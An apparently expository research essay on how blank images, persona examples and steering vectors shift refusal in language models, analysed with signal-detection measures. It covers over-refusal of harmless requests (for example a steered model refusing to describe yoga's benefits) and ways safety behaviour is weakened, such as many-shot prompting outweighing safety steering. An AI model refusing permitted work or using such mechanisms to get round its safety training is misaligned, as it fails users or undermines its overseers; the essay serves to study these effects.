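Every prompt in that study contains some instruction about how to behave. A more basic comparison would add something to the input that contains no instruction. Zhang, Feng and colleagues did this with a plain white image in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*.

The study used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. None of the requests mentions an image. Seventeen vision-language models with downloadable weights answered each request once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. Five of the models have a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, and testing them both ways gave 22 settings. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

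Zhang and colleagues call c the refusal threshold and report how far it falls, so a positive shift means more refusal. The white image produced a clear shift, meaning one whose 95 percent interval excludes zero, in 17 of the 22 settings. Ten became stricter and seven looser, with shifts from +0.76 to −0.95. A second judging model agreed on 95.3 percent of the labels, and all 16 shifts that were clear under both judges kept the same direction.

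In the stricter settings, the white image can produce the pattern one might expect from a safety prompt. Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9 percent of harmful requests with text alone and 92.5 percent with the image, while its refusal of harmless requests rose from 4.5 to 15.6 percent. Its d' stayed at 2.4. Showing that a safety prompt's meaning matters therefore requires comparing the prompt with an addition that carries no relevant meaning.

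This finding is compatible with the results of an earlier paper, although Zhang and colleagues call that paper's conclusion incorrect. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models and concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text and not on the image. With no image, the models refused between 79 and 100 percent of harmful requests and at most about 6 percent of ordinary harmless ones, so the text plainly mattered a great deal. The paper compared a blank image with no image only on harmful requests, and eight of the ten models already refused more than 90 percent of these without an image, which left little room to detect an increase in refusals. One of the two models with more room, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused 95.6 percent with a blank image, up from 85.6 percent without one.

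A white image can also reveal a blanket tendency left by safety training. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe examples with images. They tested it on MSSBench, where the same text can be safe or unsafe depending on the picture. Correct handling rose from 5 to 62 percent on the unsafe cases but fell from 99 to 64 percent on the safe ones. If every error on a safe case counts as a false alarm, d' went from about 0.8 to 0.7, so the model was no better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

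Ding and colleagues then took the safe instructions and varied only the image. The fine-tuned model refused 17.6 percent of them without an image, 32.6 percent with the matching safe picture and 42.2 percent with a white image. Since a white image contains nothing unsafe, they concluded that the gain on unsafe cases did not come from recognizing harmful intent.

### Photographs and filler text

The white image might have an effect because it is odd, or because it makes the input longer. Zhang and colleagues tested the first possibility with ordinary photographs. Attaching the same photograph to every request produced shifts that correlated at 0.97 with those of the white image across the 22 settings. A rotating set of 20 photographs gave a correlation of 0.93. The average absolute shift was also nearly the same, at 0.42 for the white image and 0.43 for the photographs.

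They also varied the size and number of blank images in 17 of the settings. Fifteen of these settings showed a clear shift, and no variation reversed its direction. A smaller image was available in 12 of the 15 and produced at least 77 percent of the standard image's effect in 11 of them.

To test the effect of length, a control condition replaced the image with neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. Length alone doesn't explain the effect in 11 of the 15 settings, because the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did in 9 of them and in the opposite direction in 2. In the other 4, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image or further. Gemma-3-12B is one of these, with a shift of +0.85 for the filler and +0.65 for the image, so its stricter behavior may be a response to any long addition.

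Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. The cause must lie partly in the model, since they all received the same image. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, both released with VLGuard, moved in opposite directions, by +0.48 and −0.85. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly stricter with its reasoning mode on and slightly looser with it off.

### The same direction and the same amount

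In 14 of the 22 settings, the white image clearly changed refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, and in all 14 the two kinds of request moved in the same direction. An input-independent shift requires more than this, because the two must also move by the same amount. The difference shows up when the overall shift is split into separate changes in z(H) and z(F), as here for five of the 22 settings:

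| Setting | Harmful refused, text → white image | Harmless refused, text → white image | Change in z(H) | Change in z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.70 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.56 | +0.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.28 | +0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.84 | −0.86 |
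| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.67 | +0.08 |

For Gemma and LLaVA, the amounts are almost equal, so d' hardly changes. For the two Qwen models, the image moved harmless requests further toward refusal than harmful ones. Both kinds of request moved the same way, but d' fell by 0.34 in the smaller model and by 0.47 in the larger one. (The larger model's change in z(H) rests on only about ten requests, since it already refused nearly all the harmful ones.)

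Pixtral counts as one of the seven looser settings, but almost all of the change was on harmful requests, and the image did not make it more willing to answer harmless ones. Because c is the average of two z values with the sign reversed, it changes even when only one of them does. A clear change in c is therefore not enough to show that an intervention affected both harmful and harmless requests.

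With the blank image, d' was lower in 8 of the 22 settings and higher in 3. In the other 11, the interval for the change included zero, though there may have been differences too small to detect. So even a blank image moved harmful and harmless requests by clearly different amounts in half the settings. But the threshold shifted more than d' did in 16 of the 22.

The results are similar in log-odds. Based on the published intervals, the estimate of k from flipped answers appears to differ significantly between harmful and harmless requests in 7 of the 14 settings where both kinds of request showed a clear shift. The largest significant difference is for MiMo-VL-7B-RL without reasoning, where the estimate is −1.46 for harmless requests and −3.24 for harmful ones.

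The estimate assumes that the model samples its answers, but these models always chose the most probable next token, so this is not a clean test of whether k is constant. If the image only lowered the refusal threshold by the same amount for every request, a model that always chose the most probable token would produce flips in one direction only. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the published figures imply that about 490 harmless requests flipped toward refusal and about 40 flipped the other way. Some of the 40 may be noise, because repeated runs were not identical. The rest would mean that the image's effect varied even among harmless requests.

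Given these results, a drop in d' is weaker evidence of damaged judgment, and a common direction is weaker evidence of a blanket prior. The image contains no information about harm, so its effect on harmful and harmless requests can differ without any new information about the request. The difference could come from how the image interacts with each request, or from evidence curves of unequal width.

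### The image's effect on hidden states

Hidden states show the same gap between direction and amount. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured how an image changed each prompt's activations at three layers in each of five models. In all 15 model-layer combinations, every prompt's activations shifted at least partly in the average direction, as measured by a positive cosine similarity with the average shift.

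A positive cosine is a loose standard. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean cosine was 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. At that angle, the common direction accounts for a little under half of a shift's squared length.

The size of the shift also depended on the image's content. In the same layer, images designed to defeat safety training moved the hidden state further than ordinary images did, although the average shifts for the two kinds had nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95. Yin and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects the presence of an image and the distance reflects how strongly the image acts. Shifts in a shared direction can therefore carry information about the input through their size, as the shifts from a rank-one weight update can.

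Zhang and colleagues examined which token positions a white image acts on when it affects refusal. In 19 of their settings, the image came after the request. These models process text from left to right, so a later image cannot alter the hidden states at the request's own tokens. The refusal threshold moved clearly in 14 of the 19, so the image must have acted at later positions, such as the tokens just before the answer. The model could still reassess the request's harm at those positions, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether it does.

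They then tested whether one fixed vector could reproduce the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They averaged the change the white image made to the hidden state of the last input token, at layer 18 of 36. Using 100 harmless requests, they added this average to requests without an image and subtracted it from requests with one. A random vector of the same size served as a control.

| Input | No change to hidden state | Average image shift | Random vector |
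|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, vector added | 44 refused | 65 refused | 39 refused |
| White image, vector removed | 81 refused | 64 refused | 79 refused |

The image raised refusals by 37. Adding its average shift to text-only requests raised refusals by 21, and removing that shift from requests with the image lowered them by 17. The random vector had no clear effect. A constant change at a single position therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect on harmless requests in this model. The other half could come from variation between requests, or from other layers and positions that the test did not change.

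The test can't show whether the vector acts equally on harmful requests. The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests both with and without the image, so refusals could have risen by at most three.

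## Persona examples in context compared with persona steering

The term "blanket prior" borrows from Bayes' rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (first posted in November 2025, revised in March 2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues use the rule itself to explain how a model takes on a persona, a character whose views it can adopt in its answers. They compare two ways of inducing a persona. One adds a steering vector to the model's hidden state. The other, in-context learning, fills the prompt with examples of the persona answering questions, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. They argue that steering changes the model's prior for the persona, while the examples add evidence for it.

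### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Let c be the target persona, c' the alternative of not adopting it, and x the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x)/p(c'|x)] = log [p(c)/p(c')] + log [p(x|c)/p(x|c')].

The left side is the log-odds of the persona. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the model giving the persona's answer equals the probability of the persona. The first term on the right, b, is the prior. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts by default.

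The second term is the evidence. In the main experiments, every example shows the persona's answer. Under the study's assumptions, a hypothesis loses likelihood for each answer it fails to predict, so c loses nothing and c' loses the same amount N times. This would make the evidence proportional to N, but earlier work found that language models gain less from each further example, with the gain from the nth example shrinking roughly as n^(−α). Summing these gains over N examples gives evidence of g·N^(1−α), where g is a constant. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice the evidence.

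For steering, the study assumes that the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the hidden state h, equal to w·h plus a constant. Adding m times the steering vector v changes this by m(w·v), whatever h is. Writing a for w·v gives the final model:

log-odds = a·m + b + g·N^(1−α).

(An intermediate equation in the paper has extra minus signs, which would make the persona less likely as examples accumulate. The final model doesn't have them.)

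The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. If a·m + b is negative, this happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/g]^(1/(1−α)).

The term a·m acts as a prior that adds the same amount to the persona's log-odds for every input. This uniformity follows from assuming that the log-odds are linear in the hidden state, so the derivation isn't evidence that real steering is uniform.

### What a shifted prior does to the switch

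Take invented values of b = −4, g = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The table gives the probability of the persona for three values of the steering push a·m:

| Examples in the prompt | Push of −2 | No steering | Push of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 144 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Without steering, the model adopts the persona at 64 examples. Steering by +2 lowers this to 16, and steering by −2 raises it to 144. Both change the log-odds by the same amount, but steering by −2 changes the number of examples more because each further example adds less evidence.

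If a developer steers a model away from a harmful persona, the model will look safer on any test with a short prompt. But steering lowers the persona's log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, while examples of the persona in the prompt keep their full effect. Bringing the persona out takes more examples than before, but someone who can supply enough of them will still do it. Safety training may have the same weakness. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that safety training changed the starting point but not the rate at which examples changed the model's behavior.

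An intervention could instead weaken the evidence, for example by halving g from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the crossover from 64 examples to 256. A push of −4 also raises it to 256, so we need other points on the curve to tell the two interventions apart. With 64 examples, the persona has a probability of 2 percent after the push and 12 percent after g is halved.

A fixed system prompt is part of the context, so it counts as evidence, but it is the same text for every request. If the prompt and the later examples are independent given the persona, the prompt adds the same amount to the persona's log-odds whatever the examples are, just as steering does. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same theory, but in its framework a prompt that calls for some trait changes the log-probability of a response by an amount that depends on the request and the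 response.

### The experiments and the fit

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 statements, one set for each persona. Three personas were based on the "dark triad" of personality traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers asked the model whether it would say each statement and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The prompts included up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. The researchers built the steering vector in the usual way, from contrasting inputs.

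The researchers fitted a, b, g and α to the average probability of a persona-consistent answer at each combination of N and m. They then tested the model on steering strengths left out of the fit:

| Model | Correlation with held-out behavior | Correlation with observed crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (main results) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.97 |

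The formula also fitted the larger Llama-3.1-70B (r = 0.98), which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The fit was somewhat weaker for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science (r = 0.87).

The correlation of 0.98 is limited evidence for the formula, because the curves run from near 0 to near 1 and many S-shaped formulas would correlate highly with them. The held-out strengths also come from the same range as the fitted ones. The crossover points test the formula more strictly, since a formula could get the general shape right and still put the switch in the wrong place.

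The formula holds only for moderate steering. At large strengths, the probability of a persona-consistent answer converged on 50 percent, even with many examples in the prompt. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

Real text also varies more than a list of matching answers, so the number of messages in an ordinary conversation is a poor substitute for N. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model rated how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and the ratings rose and fell with the plot. The researchers note that evidence from free-form text is hard to model directly because it varies so much from one text to another. Steering toward one emotion also changed the ratings of others.

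### Signs of accumulating evidence inside the model

These results concern answer probabilities, but Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the same process in hidden states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one persona, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They then expressed the hidden state at layer 6 as a mixture of three persona vectors whose weights sum to 1. As the number of statements increased from 0 to 128, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95.

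This supports the idea that examples build up evidence for a persona. It reveals little about the prior, because the three personas are weighted only against one another, and a starting weight of 1/3 doesn't show how strongly the model favors its default character. Yan and colleagues also describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational, because they did not steer these models along the persona vectors.

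*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found a similar pattern in how well a model predicts text written in character. Without a prompt describing the character, the model assigned much lower probability to the opening tokens than it did with one. The gap then shrank over several dozen tokens, as it would if the model were moving from its default persona toward the character. The paper calls this Bayesian interpretation speculative.

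Bigelow and colleagues use the term "belief" in a persona, which is different from belief in what the persona says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B adopted historical characters almost completely when system-prompted or fine-tuned to do so, but its internal representations of which statements are true did not shift to match.

### What averages can hide

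The formula describes averages over many statements, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. It therefore can't show that steering has the same effect on every input.

Suppose every statement starts with persona log-odds of −2, a probability of 12 percent. A uniform shift of +2 brings them all to 50 percent. If steering instead moves half the statements by +4 and leaves the other half alone, the first half goes to 88 percent and the second stays at 12 percent, so the average is again 50 percent.

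Testing several steering strengths would reveal a case this extreme, because half the statements would never respond. Milder variation is harder to detect. If steering affects some statements more than others, their separate S-curves average to a flatter S-curve, and a smaller fitted value of a can account for much of the difference. To test uniformity, researchers would have to compare each statement's log-odds with and without steering. This matters in practice because steering for refusal affects some requests much more than others.

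*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to infer from a straight line in log-odds that an intervention added the same thing to the hidden state for every input. The paper measured log-odds by comparing a model's probabilities for two matched answers, one showing a trait and one showing its opposite. At low steering strengths, the log-odds changed roughly linearly, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts, and at higher strengths the curve bent and flattened. LoRA and direct changes to the weights produced curves of much the same shape, even though what a weight update adds to the hidden state depends on the input.

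The formula also assumes that steering has the same strength a however many examples the prompt contains, but some findings cast doubt on this. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which persona is active, and warns that steering vectors may work less well away from the default assistant. Bigelow and colleagues also found that when they computed their vectors with examples already in the prompt, adding a single example sharply changed the vector's direction. If examples change the relevant direction, a vector taken from the default assistant could lose or gain strength as N grows.

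A persona's safety under prompting also doesn't establish its safety under steering. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of personas by how dangerous they make a model can differ between the two methods.

### A constant shift with answers that depend on content

Even if steering moved every input equally, the answers could still depend on what each input says. In each of the five datasets, the persona would answer "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half. For example, a ruthless persona would answer "Yes" to doing whatever it takes to get what it wants and "No" to feeling guilty after cheating a friend.

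Let s(x) be +1 for statements where the persona's answer is "Yes" and −1 where it is "No". If steering adds k to the log-odds of the persona's answer, the log-odds of "Yes" change by s(x)·k. With k = 2, the log-odds of the persona's answer rise by 2 for every statement, while the log-odds of "Yes" rise by 2 where the persona would say "Yes" and fall by 2 where it would say "No". The persona's answer is "Yes" for half the statements, so a vector that only raised the model's preference for "Yes" would help on that half and hurt on the other, which makes such a preference an unlikely explanation for the results.

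The steering vector contains no information about any particular statement. It makes the persona more likely, and the model uses abilities it already has to interpret each statement and determine how the persona would respond.

The same could happen with refusal. Suppose a model can answer as either of two personas. Its default persona refuses 60 percent of harmful requests, and a careful one refuses 95 percent. Both refuse 5 percent of harmless requests. Steering adds 4.4 to the log-odds of the careful persona for every request, which raises its probability from 10 to 90 percent. The model's hit rate H rises from 63.5 to 91.5 percent while its false-alarm rate F stays at 5 percent, so d' rises from 2.0 to 3.0. Shifting the prior over personas by the same amount for every request has made the model better at separating harmful from harmless requests, though it learned nothing new about harm.

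*Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that persona vectors are "gateway features", whose value determines which later pathways in the model are active. If so, steering would have to happen before the model selects those pathways, and steering in a later layer should fail to redirect the model.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which one vector has different effects under different personas. They trained a linear probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers in its default role, then used the probe's direction as a steering vector. Under each of six persona prompts, they gave the model a choice of two tasks, adding the vector at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. On average, the model chose a task about 5 percent of the time when steered most strongly against it and about 95 percent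 when steered most strongly toward it.

In open-ended answers, the same vector seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it did not measurably change how evil the default assistant's answers were. The difference between the evil persona and the assistant is weak evidence of context dependence on its own, because the same shift in log-odds can have no visible effect on a behavior that starts out extremely rare. However, a uniform push toward evil would not explain why the contrarian persona became more contrarian. The vector seems to strengthen whatever the active persona favors, so its effect depends on the context that set the persona.

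### Persona vectors across prompts and within them

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced an automated way to find a direction for a character trait. As *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes it, a strong language model writes forty questions and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. Half of the questions are for extracting the vector and half for evaluating it. The target model answers each question ten times under each prompt, and a judging model discards answers that don't show what the prompt asked for. The persona vector is the average activation on the remaining answers that show the trait minus the average on the remaining answers that don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes uses of persona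 vectors, including steering a model and monitoring its character.

Monitoring uses the projection of a hidden state onto the persona vector to predict how strongly the answer will show the trait. Chen and colleagues found that this works well across prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, but less well among prompts of the same type. The projection can correlate strongly with the trait across all prompts even when it doesn't predict differences within each type.

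For example, suppose answers score 90 on a trait under encouraging prompts and 10 under discouraging ones, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. The projections average 10 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. If scores and projections are unrelated within each group, the correlation across all answers is still 0.90. A prompt that moved every hidden state by the same amount could produce this result. We could then use the projection to tell which type of prompt the model had received, but not which answers within each group would show the trait most.

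*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested finer differences between prompts. A language model wrote five system prompts for each of five levels of each trait. The projections rose roughly in a straight line with the level, though the relationship was notably weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The projection can therefore reflect how strong a trait is, not just whether it is present. But the study compared projections with the level each prompt called for, so it doesn't show how well they predict differences between answers to the same prompt.

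Researchers build such vectors in a way that favors large contrasts. Chen and colleagues filter out answers in which the prompt failed to bring out the trait, which are the cases that would show how the effect varies within a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which used a similar procedure to map 240 traits, kept only traits for which at least ten prompt pairs produced a difference of 50 points or more on a 100-point scale.

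Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a similar gap between averages and individual cases in their paper *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They averaged a small Llama model's activations over many answers for each of 16 personas (eight deceptive, seven honest and one default assistant). The main direction of variation cleanly separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones. They then used such directions to classify individual responses in ten other datasets on deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Performance was better than chance but varied across datasets.

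### When the prompt describes the user

A persona can also belong to the user. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changed how Llama 2 13B chat represented the person making a request, for instance as altruistic or selfish. The experiment used 100 requests, most of them harmful, that another model had reworded to sound less obviously dangerous. Without intervention, Llama answered 39 percent of them. Subtracting a steering vector for a selfish user raised this to 52 percent, while subtracting a vector for refusal raised it only to 42 percent.

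Opening statements about the user's character tended to increase refusal for all kinds of requests, including the roughly one in ten that rewording had made harmless. Even flattering descriptions did this, perhaps because the model treats self-declared virtue as a warning sign. Steering, by contrast, mainly changed the answers to harmful requests. However, the model already answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a uniform push toward answering would also have had little visible effect on them.

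Ghandeharioun and colleagues also examined how the model represented the requests, and found that some user personas led it to interpret dangerous requests more charitably. Refusal counts alone might not have revealed this change in interpretation. A pure threshold account, in which only the model's willingness to answer changes, doesn't predict it. In Bayesian terms, the description of the user changes both the prior and the weight of the evidence in the request.

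Users can shift a model's persona without describing themselves. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, also from 2026, tracked the activations of Gemma-2-27B-it along personality directions in 2,940 simulated conversations. The model took on its user's style, such as ironic or diplomatic, without being instructed to.

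## Refusal steering and its uneven effect on individual requests

Steering can also act on refusal directly, without going through a persona. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the vector that much later work builds on. They ran 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the hidden states at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For one layer and one token position, the refusal direction is

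r = μ − ν,

where μ is the average hidden state over the harmful instructions and ν is the average over the harmless ones. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate, and the researchers kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a further 32 instructions of each kind.

In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding r at its own layer made the models start refusing these too. Asked to list the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B did so without steering but refused with it, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

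This happens because r is defined so that ν + r = μ. Adding r therefore moves the average harmless instruction to where the average harmful one was. It also moves the average harmful instruction to μ + r, so the distance between the two averages stays the same.

### Every linear score moves by the same amount

A linear score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, s(x) = w·h(x) + b. Researchers often use such scores to read off how harmful a request appears to the model. Adding α times a steering vector v changes any such score by the same amount for every input, as it did the log-odds in the persona formula:

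s'(x) = w·(h(x) + αv) + b = s(x) + α(w·v).

The gap in scores between harmful and harmless requests stays the same, as does the spread within each group, so d' can't change.

Adding any fixed vector, even a random one, shifts the activations at the steered layer by the same amount for every input. A uniform shift at that layer is therefore no evidence that a steering vector is shallow. The evidence has to come from how the shift affects the rest of the model.

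### What the later layers do with it

Most current transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step. If two inputs have hidden states (0, 10) and (0, 20), adding (5, 0) to both and then dividing each by its length raises the first coordinate from 0 to 0.45 for the first input but only to 0.24 for the second. As the steering strength grows, every rescaled state approaches the direction of the steering vector v, and the differences between inputs fade. Very strong steering can therefore remove the information the model needs to treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

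The feed-forward steps also contain units that respond only above a certain level. A simple unit receives a number u and outputs u if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If steering raises u by 2, the output doesn't change for a request where u starts at −3, rises by 1 for a request where u starts at −1, and rises by 2 for a request where u starts at 1.

More generally, let f(h) be the log-odds of refusal that the rest of the model computes from the hidden state h. For small α,

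f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ α ∇f(h)·v,

where the gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest from h. If f were linear, this direction would be the same everywhere. In a real model it depends on h, so the same vector can raise the log-odds of refusal for one request and lower them for another.

A uniform shift in log-odds can look selective because it changes the decision only for requests close enough to the decision boundary. Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, using models with up to 8 billion weights. All five methods made the models more willing to answer harmless queries that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, but the models still largely refused plainly harmful ones. A uniform shift could produce this result. If the log-odds of refusal are +1 for the prop-knife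 query and +6 for a plainly harmful query, a shift of −2 changes them to −1 and +4, so the model answers the first and still refuses the second. Goyal and Daumé also found that steering weakened safety on inputs unlike those used to build the steering vectors, as one would expect if the margin for refusing had shrunk.

### Inputs that move the opposite way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately, using 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each item was a question with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait. They applied the vector to each item at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-odds of the trait answer against the other one. They then fitted a straight line to the log-odds as a function of strength and called its slope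 steerability.

The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and some were negative, so steering did not have the same effect on every input. In several datasets almost half the items had negative slopes, meaning that steering toward the trait made the model less likely to choose the answer that showed it. In some datasets, including one about preferring immediate rewards, the slopes fell into two clusters.

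This kind of variation can come from something other than the content of the question. For example, a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would produce positive slopes where the trait answer is "Yes" and negative slopes where it is "No".

Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the trait answer was "Yes" or "No", or was labeled "A" or "B", even though they had balanced these options when building the vectors. The favored option differed between datasets. Adjusting for a model's general preference for one letter would not remove this effect, because that preference changes the starting log-odds and not the slope. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

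An uneven effect alone therefore does not show that steering responds to relevant content. These results also come from models choosing between fixed answers, mostly about traits and opinions, so the proportions may differ when models write refusals in free text.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines which properties of activations predict how well a steering vector works. Steering worked better when the activation differences used to compute a vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector, measured by mean cosine similarity. It also worked better when the activations for answers with and without the trait formed clearly separate clusters.

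If every difference has length 1, their mean cosine with the average vector equals that vector's length. This length is 1 when all the differences point the same way and about 0.71 when they are split evenly between two perpendicular directions. A constant vector is therefore most reliable when the trait already corresponds to nearly the same change for every input.

### Eleven directions and one trade-off

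*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of refusal on harmful and harmless requests. It computes 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, including harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. Many of the directions were quite different from each other. In Gemma-2-9B, the main safety direction and the one for incomplete questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

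Steering along any of them nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the model refused. These are the refusal rates for Gemma, averaged here over the 11 directions:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 23% |
| 30 | 96% | 55% |
| 60 | 99% | 86% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 97% |

Between strengths 10 and 30, the refusal rate for harmless requests more than doubled. An equal shift on the z scale would have raised the rate for harmful requests from 94 to 99 percent, but it reached only 96 percent. Steering therefore moved the harmless requests further than the harmful ones, and d' fell from about 2.3 to 1.6. The vector may have made the model worse at distinguishing the two, but evidence curves of unequal width could give the same result, and the rate for harmful requests had little room left to rise.

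The rates don't describe ordinary use, because Joad and colleagues chose the 200 test requests so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On these requests, even the weakest steering greatly improved discrimination between the two kinds, whichever direction they used, probably because many of the selected errors were borderline and any small disturbance corrected them. The trend across steering strengths is therefore safer evidence than the comparison with no steering.

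The directions did affect the reason Gemma gave for refusing. A language model sorted 25 refusals for each direction by the reason given. All 25 cited the model's limitations with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, and all 25 cited safety or ethics with the main safety direction. A constant vector can thus produce a particular reason for refusing without making the refusals more selective, so Gemma's talk of danger in the yoga example is weak evidence that it had come to regard yoga as dangerous.

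### Judging harm and refusing

The usual refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests, which models mostly refuse, with harmless ones, which they mostly answer. The two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so the direction could reflect either. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, which keeps harm constant. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because repeated estimates of the new direction agreed with one another at 0.77.

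*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by token position in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template's closing tokens, they were closer to those of other answered requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The hidden state therefore seems to reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

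The harmfulness direction came from the first position and the refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two.

To tell them apart, the researchers added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual relation between harm and refusal, because a word of agreement now means that the request is harmful. For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, the typical results were:

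| Direction added | Request alone | Request followed by the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |

A push toward refusing words could explain the results for the refusal direction, since "Sorry" and "No" are both such words. It also fits the results for harmful requests, where adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". A push toward particular words can't easily explain why the harmfulness direction led to refusal in one setting and to a word of agreement in the other, but a change in the model's judgment of the request explains both.

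In an online discussion of the researchers' summary, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, and that if the refusal direction only produces "No" here, it may not control refusal in the full sense. The researchers agreed that its effect may be shallow, directly producing words that express refusal. They expected mixed results if the question did not ask for one of two fixed words. This leaves open what the refusal direction represents, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the harmfulness direction does something else.

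The harmfulness vector is the same for every request, yet it changes how the model judges a request as well as its response. This is the strongest objection to treating every constant vector as a blanket tendency to refuse.

But a vector can change the model's judgment of harm without improving it. The harmfulness vector makes a request for a cake recipe look dangerous to the model. If it raises the perceived harm of every request equally, harmful and harmless requests remain as hard to separate as before, and the vector still acts as a blanket prior, though toward seeing harm rather than toward refusing. The test with the added question shows which part of the process a vector acts on, but d' is still needed to show whether the model discriminates better.

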